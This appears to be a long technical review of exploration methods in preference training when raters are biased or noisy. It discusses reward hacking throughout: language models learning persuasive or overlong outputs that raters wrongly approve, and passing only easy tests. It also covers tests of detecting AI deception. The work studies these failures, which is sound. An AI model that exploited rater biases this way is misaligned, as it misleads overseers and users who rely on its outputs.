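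In an older experiment, errors that all went in one direction made active learning fail. In *Evaluating the Impact of Coder Errors on Active Learning* (Rehbein and Ruppenhofer, 2011), a classifier had to identify which of three meanings the German verb *drohen* ("threaten") had in a sentence. People agree almost perfectly on this task, so the researchers could start from nearly clean labels and add their own errors.

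To create random errors, they replaced labels with others while keeping each meaning about as common as before. To create biased errors, they took some sentences with a rarer meaning and labeled them with the most common one. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after 500 labels.

| Error setting | Random sampling | Uncertainty sampling, random errors | Uncertainty sampling, biased errors |
|---|---|---|---|
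| 0% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| 12% | 74.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 62.4% |

Uncertainty sampling stayed ahead of random sampling throughout when errors were random, but fell behind at an error rate of around 20 percent when they were biased. That rate is well below half, as one would expect when errors all favor the same answer.

Rehbein and Ruppenhofer do not specify which kind of error the random-sampling baseline had, which weakens the comparison with it. If its errors were random, some of the gap comes from biased labels being worse for any method. The comparison between the last two columns doesn't have this problem, because both use the same selection method. At the 20 percent setting, that method lost another 7 points because the errors were biased in the same direction.

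Uncertainty sampling also didn't seem to select wrong labels more often than chance. In one run with biased errors at the 10 percent setting, the pool of 2,002 sentences contained 173 wrong labels. Uncertainty sampling selected 93 of them in 1,200 selections, slightly fewer than the 104 expected from random selection. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer had not placed the errors on especially hard sentences. Biased errors therefore do damage even when exploration doesn't select more of them, though selecting more would presumably make the damage worse.

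The experiment closest to preference training was *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), in which simulated raters compared short clips of simulated robots walking or handling objects. The researchers scored the trained robots by the true reward, so behavior that raters wrongly preferred did not count as success. One type of rater chose the wrong clip 10 percent of the time, at random. Two leading methods learned fairly efficiently from correct labels but often did poorly with raters who could make mistakes.

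On a walking task with a four-legged robot, selecting comparisons by uncertainty worked better than selecting them uniformly, even when raters could declare a tie and did so more often on the uncertain comparisons. This supports the basic case for exploration, but random errors at a rate of 10 percent can't reverse a preference. Lee and colleagues also used disagreement-based selection in every run that compared types of rater, so the poor results with wrong labels don't show whether uniform selection would have worked better.

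Seeking uncertainty can fail even when almost all the labels are right. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets of questions about images. The methods did little or no better than random selection, and some did worse. They kept choosing questions the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the image or knowing what a symbol meant. Questions that were hard or impossible to learn made up 25 to 30 percent of the data.

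When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the examples, mostly ones of this kind, active learning became up to two or three times as efficient as random selection. Labeling errors were too rare to explain the original failure. Similarly, in a small simulation in *Improve Cost Efficiency of Active Learning over Noisy Dataset*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2024) found that uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling on average when the two classes overlapped heavily, and about as well when they overlapped only slightly.

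A reward model might likewise remain uncertain about arguments whose flaws its internal representation doesn't capture, however many labels it received. Exploration would then waste labels on these arguments and lose its advantage over passive exploration, but that wouldn't by itself teach the reward model to prefer bad outputs.

### What guarantees survive wrong labels?

Theorists study a similar problem called the dueling bandit. In each round, a learner picks two options and sees which one wins. Its regret is how much worse it does than if it had always picked the best option. Some of this work lets an adversary corrupt the labels but still measures regret by the true reward. This setup separates true quality from rater judgment, unlike the proofs for optimistic preference training described earlier.

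Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, give a bound for an optimistic method. It chooses pairs with high estimated rewards and adds a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. It also gives less weight to labels on uncertain pairs when it fits the rewards. Its regret grows no faster than

d√T + dC

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how raters' choices respond to reward. Here T is the number of rounds, d is the number of features the reward depends on, and C is the number of labels the adversary reverses.

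Dividing by T, the number of rounds, gives the average regret per round, d/√T + dC/T. If C, the number of reversed labels, grows more slowly than T, both terms go to zero and the learner's choices become nearly as good as the best ones. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the second term stays constant as T grows.

The difference is large at realistic scales. In a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so about 1,000 reversed labels would not change the bound much. If 20 percent of the labels were reversed, that would be 200,000 labels, and the second term would be 200 times the first.

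The factor of d makes this worse. Di and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their bound by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. With 1,000 features, reversing roughly one label in 1,000 could then cause a lasting loss. This is plausible if a learner spreads its labels over many features, because an adversary can hide the value of one feature by corrupting only the few labels that would reveal it.

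Other bounds also stop guaranteeing that average regret goes to zero once total corruption grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) considers a fixed list of options, one of which beats all the others, and its average regret goes to zero as long as total corruption grows more slowly than T. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) limits total corruption to the order of T^ρ, so corruption in proportion to T would mean ρ = 1. It also shows that making a method robust to wrong labels can increase its regret when every label is correct. The regret of one method can then be at least of order T^(1−α), where α is a setting of at most ¼. With α = ¼, that is about 32,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T, leaving out constants.

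A developer would also need to know roughly how many wrong labels to expect. Di and colleagues' method requires the developer to choose a tolerance in advance, and if more labels are reversed than it allows, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Setting the tolerance very high raises the regret bound, even if most labels are right.

All these results concern the worst case. If 20 percent of labels are wrong at random, the number of wrong labels also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the calculation at the start of this section shows that the better output stays ahead. Di and colleagues' adversary is much more harmful because it sees each pair and the correct label before deciding whether to reverse that label.

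Rater bias falls between random error and an adversary because raters make the same mistake each time without trying to mislead the learner. In the example with outputs B and C, accurate raters would choose C over B about 65 percent of the time, while the biased raters choose it about 40 percent of the time. An adversary would have the same effect by switching about a quarter of the labels on that pair from C to B in every round.

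But the lower bound applies to every method, including passive exploration. Di and colleagues also cite a 2021 result by Bogunovic and colleagues on a related problem with numerical rewards instead of comparisons. In that problem, a simple method without optimism has nearly optimal regret, plus a term for corruption, if the situations the learner faces are varied enough. The guarantees for either approach can therefore fail when raters are biased, and the bounds give no general reason to expect optimism to do worse.

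## Do experiments show optimism increasing or reducing reward hacking?

Theory doesn't settle whether optimism does more harm than passive exploration when raters are biased. Most published experiments with language models favor optimism, but in several of them the same simulated rater labels the outputs and grades the final model. Such experiments can show optimism correcting a reward model that mispredicts the rater, but not whether optimism leads the model to produce more outputs that fool the rater, because the rater grades those outputs as good.

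| Experiment | Source of labels | Main judge | Scores with objective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model built on Gemini Pro | The same model | None |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model | One worked example |
| SELM | PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters | GPT-4, on public benchmarks | Yes |
| XPO | Preference model with 8 billion parameters | GPT-4, on public benchmarks | Yes |
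| SE-POPO | Reward model with 8 billion parameters | The same model | Yes |
| General Exploratory Bonus | Reward model with 8 billion parameters | The same model | Yes |

### When the rater is also the judge

Dwaracherla and colleagues used a simulated rater that correctly predicted about 75 percent of held-out human choices. The much smaller Gemini Nano learned from this simulator. To test a reward model, they had Gemini Nano write 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts and kept the answer with the highest learned reward. The win rate is the simulator's average probability of preferring that answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

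Asghari and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. On 1,000 new prompts, they used the simulator to compare the model's answers with those it gave before preference training. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

Exploration alone does not account for this tenfold saving. The offline method collected every label on outputs from the original model, while the exploring method updated both the reward model and the language model after each batch of 64 labels. A fairer comparison is with the online method, which updated just as often but picked two of the 16 candidate outputs at random. Information-directed exploration beat that method too, but the published savings are all relative to offline training. Information-directed exploration also selects for uncertainty rather than for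 possible high reward, so the result supports exploration in general more than optimism.

The paper's much larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended both. The exploration curve reaches a win rate at one million labels that the offline curve reaches only at one billion, which is 5,000 times as many labels as the offline method had in the experiment. The curves follow the formula

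win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. This formula assumes that the win rate keeps rising toward 100 percent. Even if that assumption is right, the win rate measures only how often the simulator approves.

Such a win rate can hide a drop in true quality, as the earlier example with outputs A and B shows. Raters correctly scored A at 0.8, but they scored B at 1.0 when its true quality was 0.3. Suppose exploration leads a model to produce B instead of A. A simulator with the same bias as the raters would prefer B in 55 percent of comparisons, so the experiment would report an improvement. A judge of true quality would prefer B in only 38 percent.

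The covariance formula leads to the same conclusion. If the rater's score also defines success, overrating is zero for every output, so its covariance with the reward model's uncertainty is also zero, whichever outputs the method selects.

The simulators learned from human choices, so they probably share some human biases. If people wrongly favor assertive answers, a simulator may too, and a more efficient method will learn to write such answers from fewer labels. A tenfold reduction in labels could therefore apply to learning the rater's mistakes as well as to learning what is good.

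Both experiments also used a rater much larger than the model it was rating. The researchers chose a larger rater because human preferences may be more complex than anything the learning model can represent. That makes sense for testing whether a reward model can learn from people, but the concern about exploration is about the opposite case, where the rater can't follow the output.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use the same rater to give training feedback and judge the results in their main tests of SE-POPO. They argue that people would do both in real use, so tests with a different judge offer little insight into practice. This is reasonable if the aim is to please the same people, but a wrong medical answer can harm a patient who follows it even if a rater found it convincing.

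### What a shared judge can measure

A shared judge can still detect one kind of reward hacking, where an output earns a high learned reward that the rater would not confirm. Dwaracherla and colleagues selected the answer with the highest learned reward out of 100, which tended to favor answers whose reward was overestimated. The simulator then rated those answers lower, which reduced the win rate.

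Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate, averaged over five runs. It did much better than Boltzmann exploration, which favors outputs with high predicted reward but doesn't estimate uncertainty. This is good evidence that seeking outputs that might be best corrects a reward model's mistakes about its rater.

Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept collecting labels on outputs that already looked poor. Optimism seems to do better because it concentrates labels on the outputs that could plausibly be best. When raters are biased, wrong labels on those outputs also do the most damage.

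The test gave reward hacking fairly little room to develop. The language model itself never changed, so its outputs couldn't become more persuasive in response to the labels. Picking the best of n outputs moves a model away from its starting point by a KL divergence of

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 3.6 for n = 100. Other studies of reward hacking have searched much further.

The exploration bonuses have much smaller effects than these ensemble methods, even when the rater scores the outputs. In the tests of SE-POPO, three rounds of iterative DPO produced a win rate of 72.4 percent on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0 for XPO and 73.3 for SE-POPO. Li and colleagues tested SELM, XPO and VPO on two language models. Three of the six win rates were higher than iterative DPO's and three were lower. The three versions of their own General Exploratory Bonus beat iterative DPO by 1.2 to 2.6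 points under the KL penalty.

One reason is that developers use very small bonuses. Li and colleagues found that performance stayed stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main training loss. A larger bonus made the results worse, and a smaller one had no noticeable effect. XPO's developers halved their already small optimism weight after the first round and set it to zero in the third. They also drew both outputs in each pair from the current model, although in their theory one comes from the reference model. Experiments with such mild optimism provide little evidence about the benefits or harms of stronger optimism.

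### Judges that did not supply the labels

Scoring a model with a judge other than its rater can show whether the model has learned to exploit that rater's quirks. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 as the judge and reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for GPT-4's preference for longer answers. The table shows this win rate after the last round of training with a KL penalty.

| Experiment | Iterative DPO | With optimism |
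|---|---|---|
| SELM, starting from Zephyr | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM, starting from Llama-3 | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| XPO, developers' own test | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| XPO, tested alongside SE-POPO | 36.1% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 36.1% | 40.1% |
| General Exploratory Bonus, three versions | 25.7% | 24.9%, 26.1% and 28.3% |

Optimistic methods did better in all but one comparison. But most gaps are around two points, and XPO's developers warn that changing the random seed can shift a win rate by three or four points. Each group was also testing its own method, except in the second XPO result. The SELM comparison is one of the more careful ones because Zhang and colleagues tuned the main training settings for iterative DPO and then reused them for SELM. In head-to-head comparisons of models trained from Zephyr, SELM also beat iterative DPO that had trained on twice as much data.

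This experiment is also informative about weak raters, because PairRM, which supplied the labels, is many times smaller than the Zephyr and Llama-3 models it rated and a much weaker judge than GPT-4. If SELM had mainly found ways to exploit PairRM's errors, GPT-4 would probably have rated its answers lower than those from iterative DPO, but it rated them slightly higher. This is mildly reassuring, but GPT-4's ratings can't reveal biases it shares with PairRM, such as a preference for confident or neatly organized answers.

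The results are less reassuring for strong optimism. Zhang and colleagues found that a very small optimism weight gave almost the same results as iterative DPO, while a large one could be "overly optimistic and thus not very effective" on AlpacaEval. They also found that raising the weight moved the model's outputs toward higher PairRM scores. If this trend continued at the largest weights, PairRM scores rose while GPT-4's ratings did not. We would expect this pattern if strong optimism exploits its rater, but a large bonus can also damage a model by outweighing the labels in training, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

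Zhang and colleagues cite the higher implied rewards of SELM's outputs, compared with those of iterative DPO, as further evidence that SELM explores actively. This adds little, because bad outputs would also have high implied rewards if the model strongly favored them.

Raters may reward length too much. SELM's answers were about as long as those from iterative DPO, but Chen and colleagues found slight "length exploitation" in XPO and SE-POPO. On AlpacaEval, SE-POPO's answers were 9, 13 and 4 percent longer than those from iterative DPO after the first, second and third rounds. XPO's were 2, 8 and 4 percent longer.

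They attribute this to the bonus, which lowers the probability of sampled outputs relative to the reference model and so favors longer text. Their full objective includes a second term that should push the other way, but they left it out because it was too slow to compute. Even so, optimism caused only a small part of the lengthening. Average answer length rose from 1,182 characters in the starting model to 2,257 after three rounds of iterative DPO, compared with 2,358 for SE-POPO. With the shared judge, SE-POPO leads iterative DPO by only about one point, so the extra length might explain the difference.

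### Scores with right answers

Tests with known answers provide a partial check that doesn't depend on taste. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, for SELM and XPO after every round.

| Starting model and method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, iterative DPO | 47.2 | 45.5 | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 47.2 | 46.3 | 46.2 | 43.8 |
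| Llama-3 in the SELM experiment, iterative DPO | 76.7 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3 in the SELM experiment, SELM | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3 in the XPO experiment, iterative DPO | 73.5 | 77.8 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3 in the XPO experiment, XPO | 73.5 | 76.6 | 75.5 | 76.0 |

In the Zephyr results, both SELM and iterative DPO show a pattern that resembles reward hacking, with win rates rising as math scores fall. Between the first and third rounds, SELM's length-controlled win rate rose from 20.5 to 24.3 percent while its math score fell from 46.3 to 43.8. The last round accounted for about two-thirds of that rise and nearly all of that fall. Iterative DPO's win rate rose from 20.5 to 22.2 percent, and its math score fell from 45.5 to 43.2. Measured from the shared starting model, SELM lost 3.4 points in math and iterative DPO lost 4.0.

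The decline is therefore not specific to optimism. Preference training doesn't always cause it either, since both methods raised math scores when they started from Llama-3. The final difference between SELM and iterative DPO on Zephyr is 0.6 points, about eight of the test's 1,319 problems, which could easily be due to chance.

In the XPO experiment, optimism seems to have kept the math score from falling. Iterative DPO ended slightly below the starting model, while XPO ended 2.5 points above it. XPO's developers call the drop under iterative DPO an obvious regression, though their warning about random seeds applies to all their results. XPO used no optimism bonus in the third round, so any benefit came from the first two.

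TruthfulQA is perhaps more relevant to the concern about raters, because its questions invite common misconceptions. After three rounds, SELM and iterative DPO scored within 0.1 points of each other on TruthfulQA with both starting models. In the XPO experiment, iterative DPO scored 61.8 percent and XPO 59.7, both above the starting model's 53.4. Across nine academic tests, Chen and colleagues found SE-POPO best on four, iterative DPO on three and XPO on two. Optimism did not consistently raise or lower scores in these experiments.

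GSM8K scores measure how well the final model solves new math problems, not whether raters overrated the outputs they saw during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute falling scores to the "alignment tax", a loss of other abilities that often accompanies preference training. A model can lose these abilities even if every label is correct. It can also keep its math ability while learning to write persuasive nonsense about law or history.

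On MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems, three versions of the General Exploratory Bonus scored 68.4 to 71.0 percent under the KL penalty, and iterative DPO scored 67.6. The version with the best math score had the lowest AlpacaEval win rate of the three, slightly below iterative DPO's. This is the opposite of reward hacking, in which approval rises but correctness doesn't, though the largest math gain over iterative DPO was only 17 problems.

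Li and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the labels indicated correctness. They took about 17,000 math problems and removed those that their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. This left about 12,000 for which passive sampling would rarely find a right answer. An automatic verifier checked the answers, and each training pair contained one correct answer and one wrong one.

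They counted a test problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was right.

| Test | DPO | Three versions of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

This is the clearest evidence that training with an exploration bonus can find good outputs that ordinary training misses. All three versions improved on all three tests, with the largest gains on the harder competition problems. However, a model scored on the best of 16 attempts can improve by varying its answers more, without giving correct answers more often.

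The experiment also avoids rater error by using labels that depend on correctness. The verifier checks only the final result, so a wrong answer gets no credit for being persuasive. The gains therefore show what exploration can achieve with reliable labels, and they may not carry over to raters who can be fooled.

Asghari and colleagues give one example in which the exploring method's answer is objectively better. The question is how far someone walked at 10 kilometers per hour if walking at 14 would have taken them 20 kilometers farther. The model trained offline set up the right equations but made an algebra mistake and concluded that none of the options was correct. The model trained with information-directed exploration gave a shorter explanation and the right answer, 50 kilometers. The example is hand-picked, but it shows that the method's higher approval sometimes comes from better reasoning.

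### Over-optimization across rounds

If training continues long enough against a fixed reward model, the learned reward usually keeps rising after the outputs have started to get worse, which is called over-optimization. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues introduced the standard way to study it in 2023. A large "gold" reward model supplies labels in place of people, and smaller "proxy" reward models learn from those labels. Researchers then train against a proxy and use the gold model to score the resulting outputs. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more labels reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it.

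The ensemble paper repeated this setup with 46,000 prompts and trained five proxies on the same labels. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They picked the best of up to 12,500 outputs, which at the maximum gives a KL divergence of about 8.4, compared with 3.6 in the Gemini Nano experiment. With the reversed labels, choosing outputs by the average of the five proxies' scores led to over-optimization, but choosing by the lowest score did not.

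This suggests that the proxies often disagreed on the outputs with inflated rewards. An optimistic method would seek out many of the same outputs. Using optimism as a training objective without new labels would therefore probably make over-optimization worse. But if optimism were used to choose outputs for the gold model to label before training, the labels would lower the inflated rewards. The experiment collected its labels only once, so it doesn't show how much fresh labels would have helped.

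There is some evidence that fresh labels help. Asghari and colleagues tested a periodic method that collects 25,600 labels, retrains the reward model and language model from their starting points, and then collects the next labels on the new language model's outputs. It did much better than offline training. They report that shorter periods improve results more, although retraining more often takes more computing time. Fresh labels cover the kinds of outputs the language model has recently begun to produce, so they can correct the reward model's errors on those outputs.

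The new comparisons also have to be informative. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO in two ways, comparing the current model's outputs either with each other or with outputs from the original model. After three rounds, the model trained the first way beat the original 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.4 percent for the model trained the second way. In the second method, the rater nearly always preferred the current model's output, so the comparisons revealed little about how to improve it further.

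But fresh labels correct only the reward model's errors in predicting its rater's judgments. In the gold-model setup, over-optimization is visible because the gold model both supplies accurate labels and measures the result. If a biased rater supplied the fresh labels, the learned reward and the rater's approval could rise together for many rounds while true quality fell, without the gap between them that usually signals a problem. Wen and colleagues saw a version of this when raters approved more of the trained models' outputs although correctness barely changed.

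Frequent labeling also doesn't guarantee stable training. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods "tank" after some number of batches. The win rate measured by the simulator falls when this happens, so the model isn't exploiting errors in the simulator. Developers can return to an earlier version or train more slowly, but both limit how good the model becomes.

Asghari and colleagues solve this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each output's training signal. For a pair of outputs, the usual signal for each is the predicted probability that the rater prefers it to the other, minus one half. If the reward model gives the better output a 70 percent chance of being preferred, its signal is +0.2 and the other output's is −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 changes these to +0.25 and −0.15, so training pushes the better output up more strongly than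 it pushes the worse one down. The nudge prevented the collapse without slowing training.

They don't explain why it works, but Zhang and colleagues' description of DPO suggests a possible reason. DPO tends to lower the probability of outputs the reference model would write, which raises the probability of outputs nobody has seen. If something similar happens in online training, the model could start producing poor outputs faster than new labels can correct it. The nudge would counteract this by keeping more probability on outputs the model has sampled.

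The SELM and XPO bonus has roughly the opposite effect, because it lowers the probability of outputs sampled from the reference model. The method with the largest reported reduction in labels therefore explores only through the pairs it chooses, while its training signal favors outputs the model already writes.

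## How can exploration be kept when raters are unreliable?

Random rater error, too few labels for the reward model, and a bias that most raters share are different problems. A remedy for one can fail to help with another or make it worse.

### Asking more raters

Having several raters judge each comparison reduces random error, but it makes errors from a shared bias look more certain and costs several times as much as a single label. Suppose the raters judge independently and the majority decides. If each rater is wrong 30 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 21.6 percent of the time with three raters and 16.3 percent with five. If a persuasive output fools each rater 70 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 78.4 percent of the time with three raters and 83.7 percent with five.

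Raters' errors are partly independent and partly shared. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority of about five ratings was right 80.6 percent of the time. If the sentences had been equally hard and the errors independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90 percent of the time. Many of the errors must therefore have fallen on the same sentences.

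*Noisy Batch Active Learning with Deterministic Annealing* (Gupta, Sahu and Lin, 2019) describes an experiment on a dataset of sound clips in which each clip was given the majority label of five crowdworkers. For some types of sound, 10 percent of these labels were still wrong.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined the answers of up to three people per question. This raised accuracy on QuALITY reading questions from 51.5 to 61.1 percent. On SHADE-Arena, one of their tests of whether people can detect deception by an AI, individuals were right 43.8 percent of the time and majority votes 42.2 percent. That drop is only about one question out of 64, but the extra raters clearly didn't help.

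The votes alone don't show a developer which case applies.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Di and colleagues limit how much harm a single wrong label can do. When their method fits the reward, it gives each comparison a weight of

min(1, α/u)

where u is the current uncertainty about how the two outputs differ, and α is a setting. A comparison with u below α counts fully. With α = 0.1, a comparison with a u of 0.5 counts as only a fifth of a label.

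A label shifts the estimate by roughly its weight times u, and the formula keeps this product at or below α. This limit holds even if an adversary reverses labels exactly where the reward model is most uncertain. Developers set α lower when they expect more wrong labels.

The method's exploration bonus is a multiple of u, the same uncertainty it uses to discount labels, so it favors uncertain pairs when requesting labels and then gives those labels less weight. Take a single feature with a starting uncertainty of 1, leaving out constants. Halving the uncertainty takes three labels at full weight but about 20 with α = 0.1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 180 labels instead of 99. The proportional increase in labels is largest at the beginning, when exploration was supposed to save them.

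The protection also ends once u falls below α, because every new label then counts fully, whether or not it is right. If a persuasive style fools 60 percent of raters, the reward model still learns to score it higher, only more slowly. Di and colleagues assume that a minority of labels are wrong, and they tested the method on synthetic data. The method suits occasional sabotage or carelessness better than biases that raters share.

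### Exploring with optimism, training with pessimism

A developer can use optimistic estimates of how good unfamiliar outputs are while collecting labels, then switch to pessimistic estimates when training the final model. Pessimism is safer at that point because raters are no longer checking the estimates.

VPO, the method of Mei and colleagues, can do either by changing one sign. It fits the reward by minimizing

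misfit to the labels − s · α · J*

Here J* is the highest value of the KL-penalized objective that any language model could achieve under the candidate reward, and α sets the strength of the term. The method favors rewards under which the best model does very well when s = +1, and only moderately well when s = −1. The minus sign reverses VPO's exploration bonus, so it pulls the language model toward the calibration distribution.

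Mei and colleagues tested the plus (optimistic) and minus (pessimistic) signs in separate experiments. For the pessimistic version, they used multiple-choice science questions and paired each right answer with each wrong one. The accuracy of models trained with DPO dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps, while the accuracy of those trained with VPO stayed steady. This is good evidence that pessimism reduces over-optimization on a fixed dataset, but the labels came from an answer key, so they contained no rater error. Mei and colleagues did not try exploring with the plus sign and then training a final model on the same labels with the minus sign.

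Hahami and colleagues give a pessimistic reward that works for any distribution of possible rewards r:

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

E is the average over that distribution. The optimistic version replaces both minus signs with plus signs. If an output's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and β = 1, the average of exp(−r) is (1 + 0.368)/2 = 0.684, and its negative logarithm is 0.38. Uncertainty has lowered the reward by 0.12 from its mean of 0.5.

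| β | Pessimistic reward | Mean | Optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.93 |

The pessimistic reward approaches the mean as β grows and the worst possible value as β shrinks. The simpler formula for bell curves, μ − σ²/(2β), would give −0.75 at β = 0.1, lower than any reward this output could have.

Now suppose the output's true quality is 0 but raters consistently judge it to be 1. After enough labels, the reward model puts all its probability on a reward of 1. The formula then returns exactly 1 for every value of β, so the bad output gets no penalty. An ensemble doesn't help if its members have learned the same error. Hahami and colleagues, who report no experiments, acknowledge that the formula is only as informative as the distribution it starts from. Exploration can make this worse, because each biased label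 it collects removes some of the uncertainty that pessimism relies on.

Another form of pessimism penalizes unfamiliar outputs directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies it to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts unusual answers poorly, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score. Some exploration methods add the same kind of error to the reward as a bonus.

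The table gives the percentage of correct answers when N was 512, with the best result at any N in brackets.

| Test | Learned reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 81.1 (82.6) | 80.3 (81.3) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.9 (13.6) |
| BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks | 1.7 (17.3) | 11.0 (18.5) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On all three tests, subtracting the penalty reduced the damage from searching more widely. On the two harder tests, though, ignoring the learned reward worked best, so much of the benefit seems to come from choosing ordinary answers. This hinders exploration, because the method would penalize an unfamiliar answer whether it was excellent or bad.

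These tests used answer keys and a fixed reward model, so they don't show what would happen with biased raters. Suppose exploration finds a persuasive style, raters approve of it, and training makes it common. If the developer retrains the small network on the new model's outputs, the style becomes familiar and the penalty disappears. If the developer keeps the old network, it still penalizes the style, but it also penalizes real improvements that are equally unfamiliar.

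### Helping raters judge the selected outputs

A developer can't use pessimism to detect that raters are wrong. Correcting a bias that raters share takes better judgments, which cost more per label. If exploration needs a tenth as many labels as offline training, as it did in Asghari and colleagues' comparison, a developer could spend ten times as much on each label within the same budget.

In most recent experiments on helping raters, the help comes from an AI assistant. Jain and colleagues built one that searches the web, selects evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict. They tested how different parts of its output helped raters on 280 sentences it was unsure about. Xu and colleagues showed people the two answers GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. In both experiments, the help worked much better when the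 AI system was right.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and evidence (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0%, not significant |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% → 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" (Jain and colleagues) | No significant change | No significant change |
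| Two most likely answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, not significant |

The last column matters most for rater bias, and none of its improvements is statistically significant. Xu and colleagues found that overall accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent with the two suggested answers, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions rather than because they overrode wrong ones. In the fact-checking experiment, the column combines false sentences that the assistant accepted with true ones that it rejected, so it doesn't measure approval of false sentences alone.

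Showing raters evidence without a verdict seems the safest of these options. It raised overall accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3 to 73.3 percent and didn't make raters noticeably less accurate when the assistant was wrong. A full explanation with a verdict helped more when the assistant was right but misled raters when it was wrong, much as a persuasive output does.

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on QuALITY and 18 on a set of very hard academic questions, though each result comes from at most about 30 questions. Accuracy didn't rise on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation, not whether the AI system in it was being deceptive. Breaking up a task may therefore help raters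 only if the parts expose the kind of flaw they are missing.

More time and better tools can also backfire. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people researched long GPT-4 answers online and came away more confident in them, even the incorrect ones. They knew the model was usually right, which may have led them to look for support instead of mistakes. Hiding which system wrote an output, or how good that system usually is, might reduce this effect.

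In the other study, 192 people answered questions that GPT-4 got right 75 percent of the time. Reading its arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Jain and colleagues found no such improvement from opposing arguments, so the evidence that such arguments help is mixed.

Model-written critiques have a similar limit. Jain and colleagues cite 2024 work on CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in other models' outputs. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critiques can still help in preference training if raters would otherwise work unaided, though the developer would then depend largely on the critic's accuracy.

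Practice may be a cheaper way to improve accuracy. When Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of raters for a later round, individual accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. In that round, showing raters evidence no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the full explanation, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. The rise could partly reflect which raters returned, but it suggests that developers should retest assistance as raters gain experience.

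The case for expert raters is plausible but less direct. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than people or the model alone. They concluded that this was probably partly because people had knowledge the model lacked. This supports having lawyers rate legal arguments, though the advantage should shrink as models learn more of what specialists know.

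Tools that run code address a narrower problem, and nothing comparable exists for a policy memo. Wen and colleagues' raters had to think of their own tests, usually only a few. If a wrong program fails on one input in five, four random tests miss the fault 41 percent of the time, while 34 miss it about 0.05 percent of the time. A tool that generates many varied tests could therefore prevent many wrong approvals. The tests must differ from those used in training, because a model rewarded for passing easy tests can learn to pass only those.

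### Abstentions and audits

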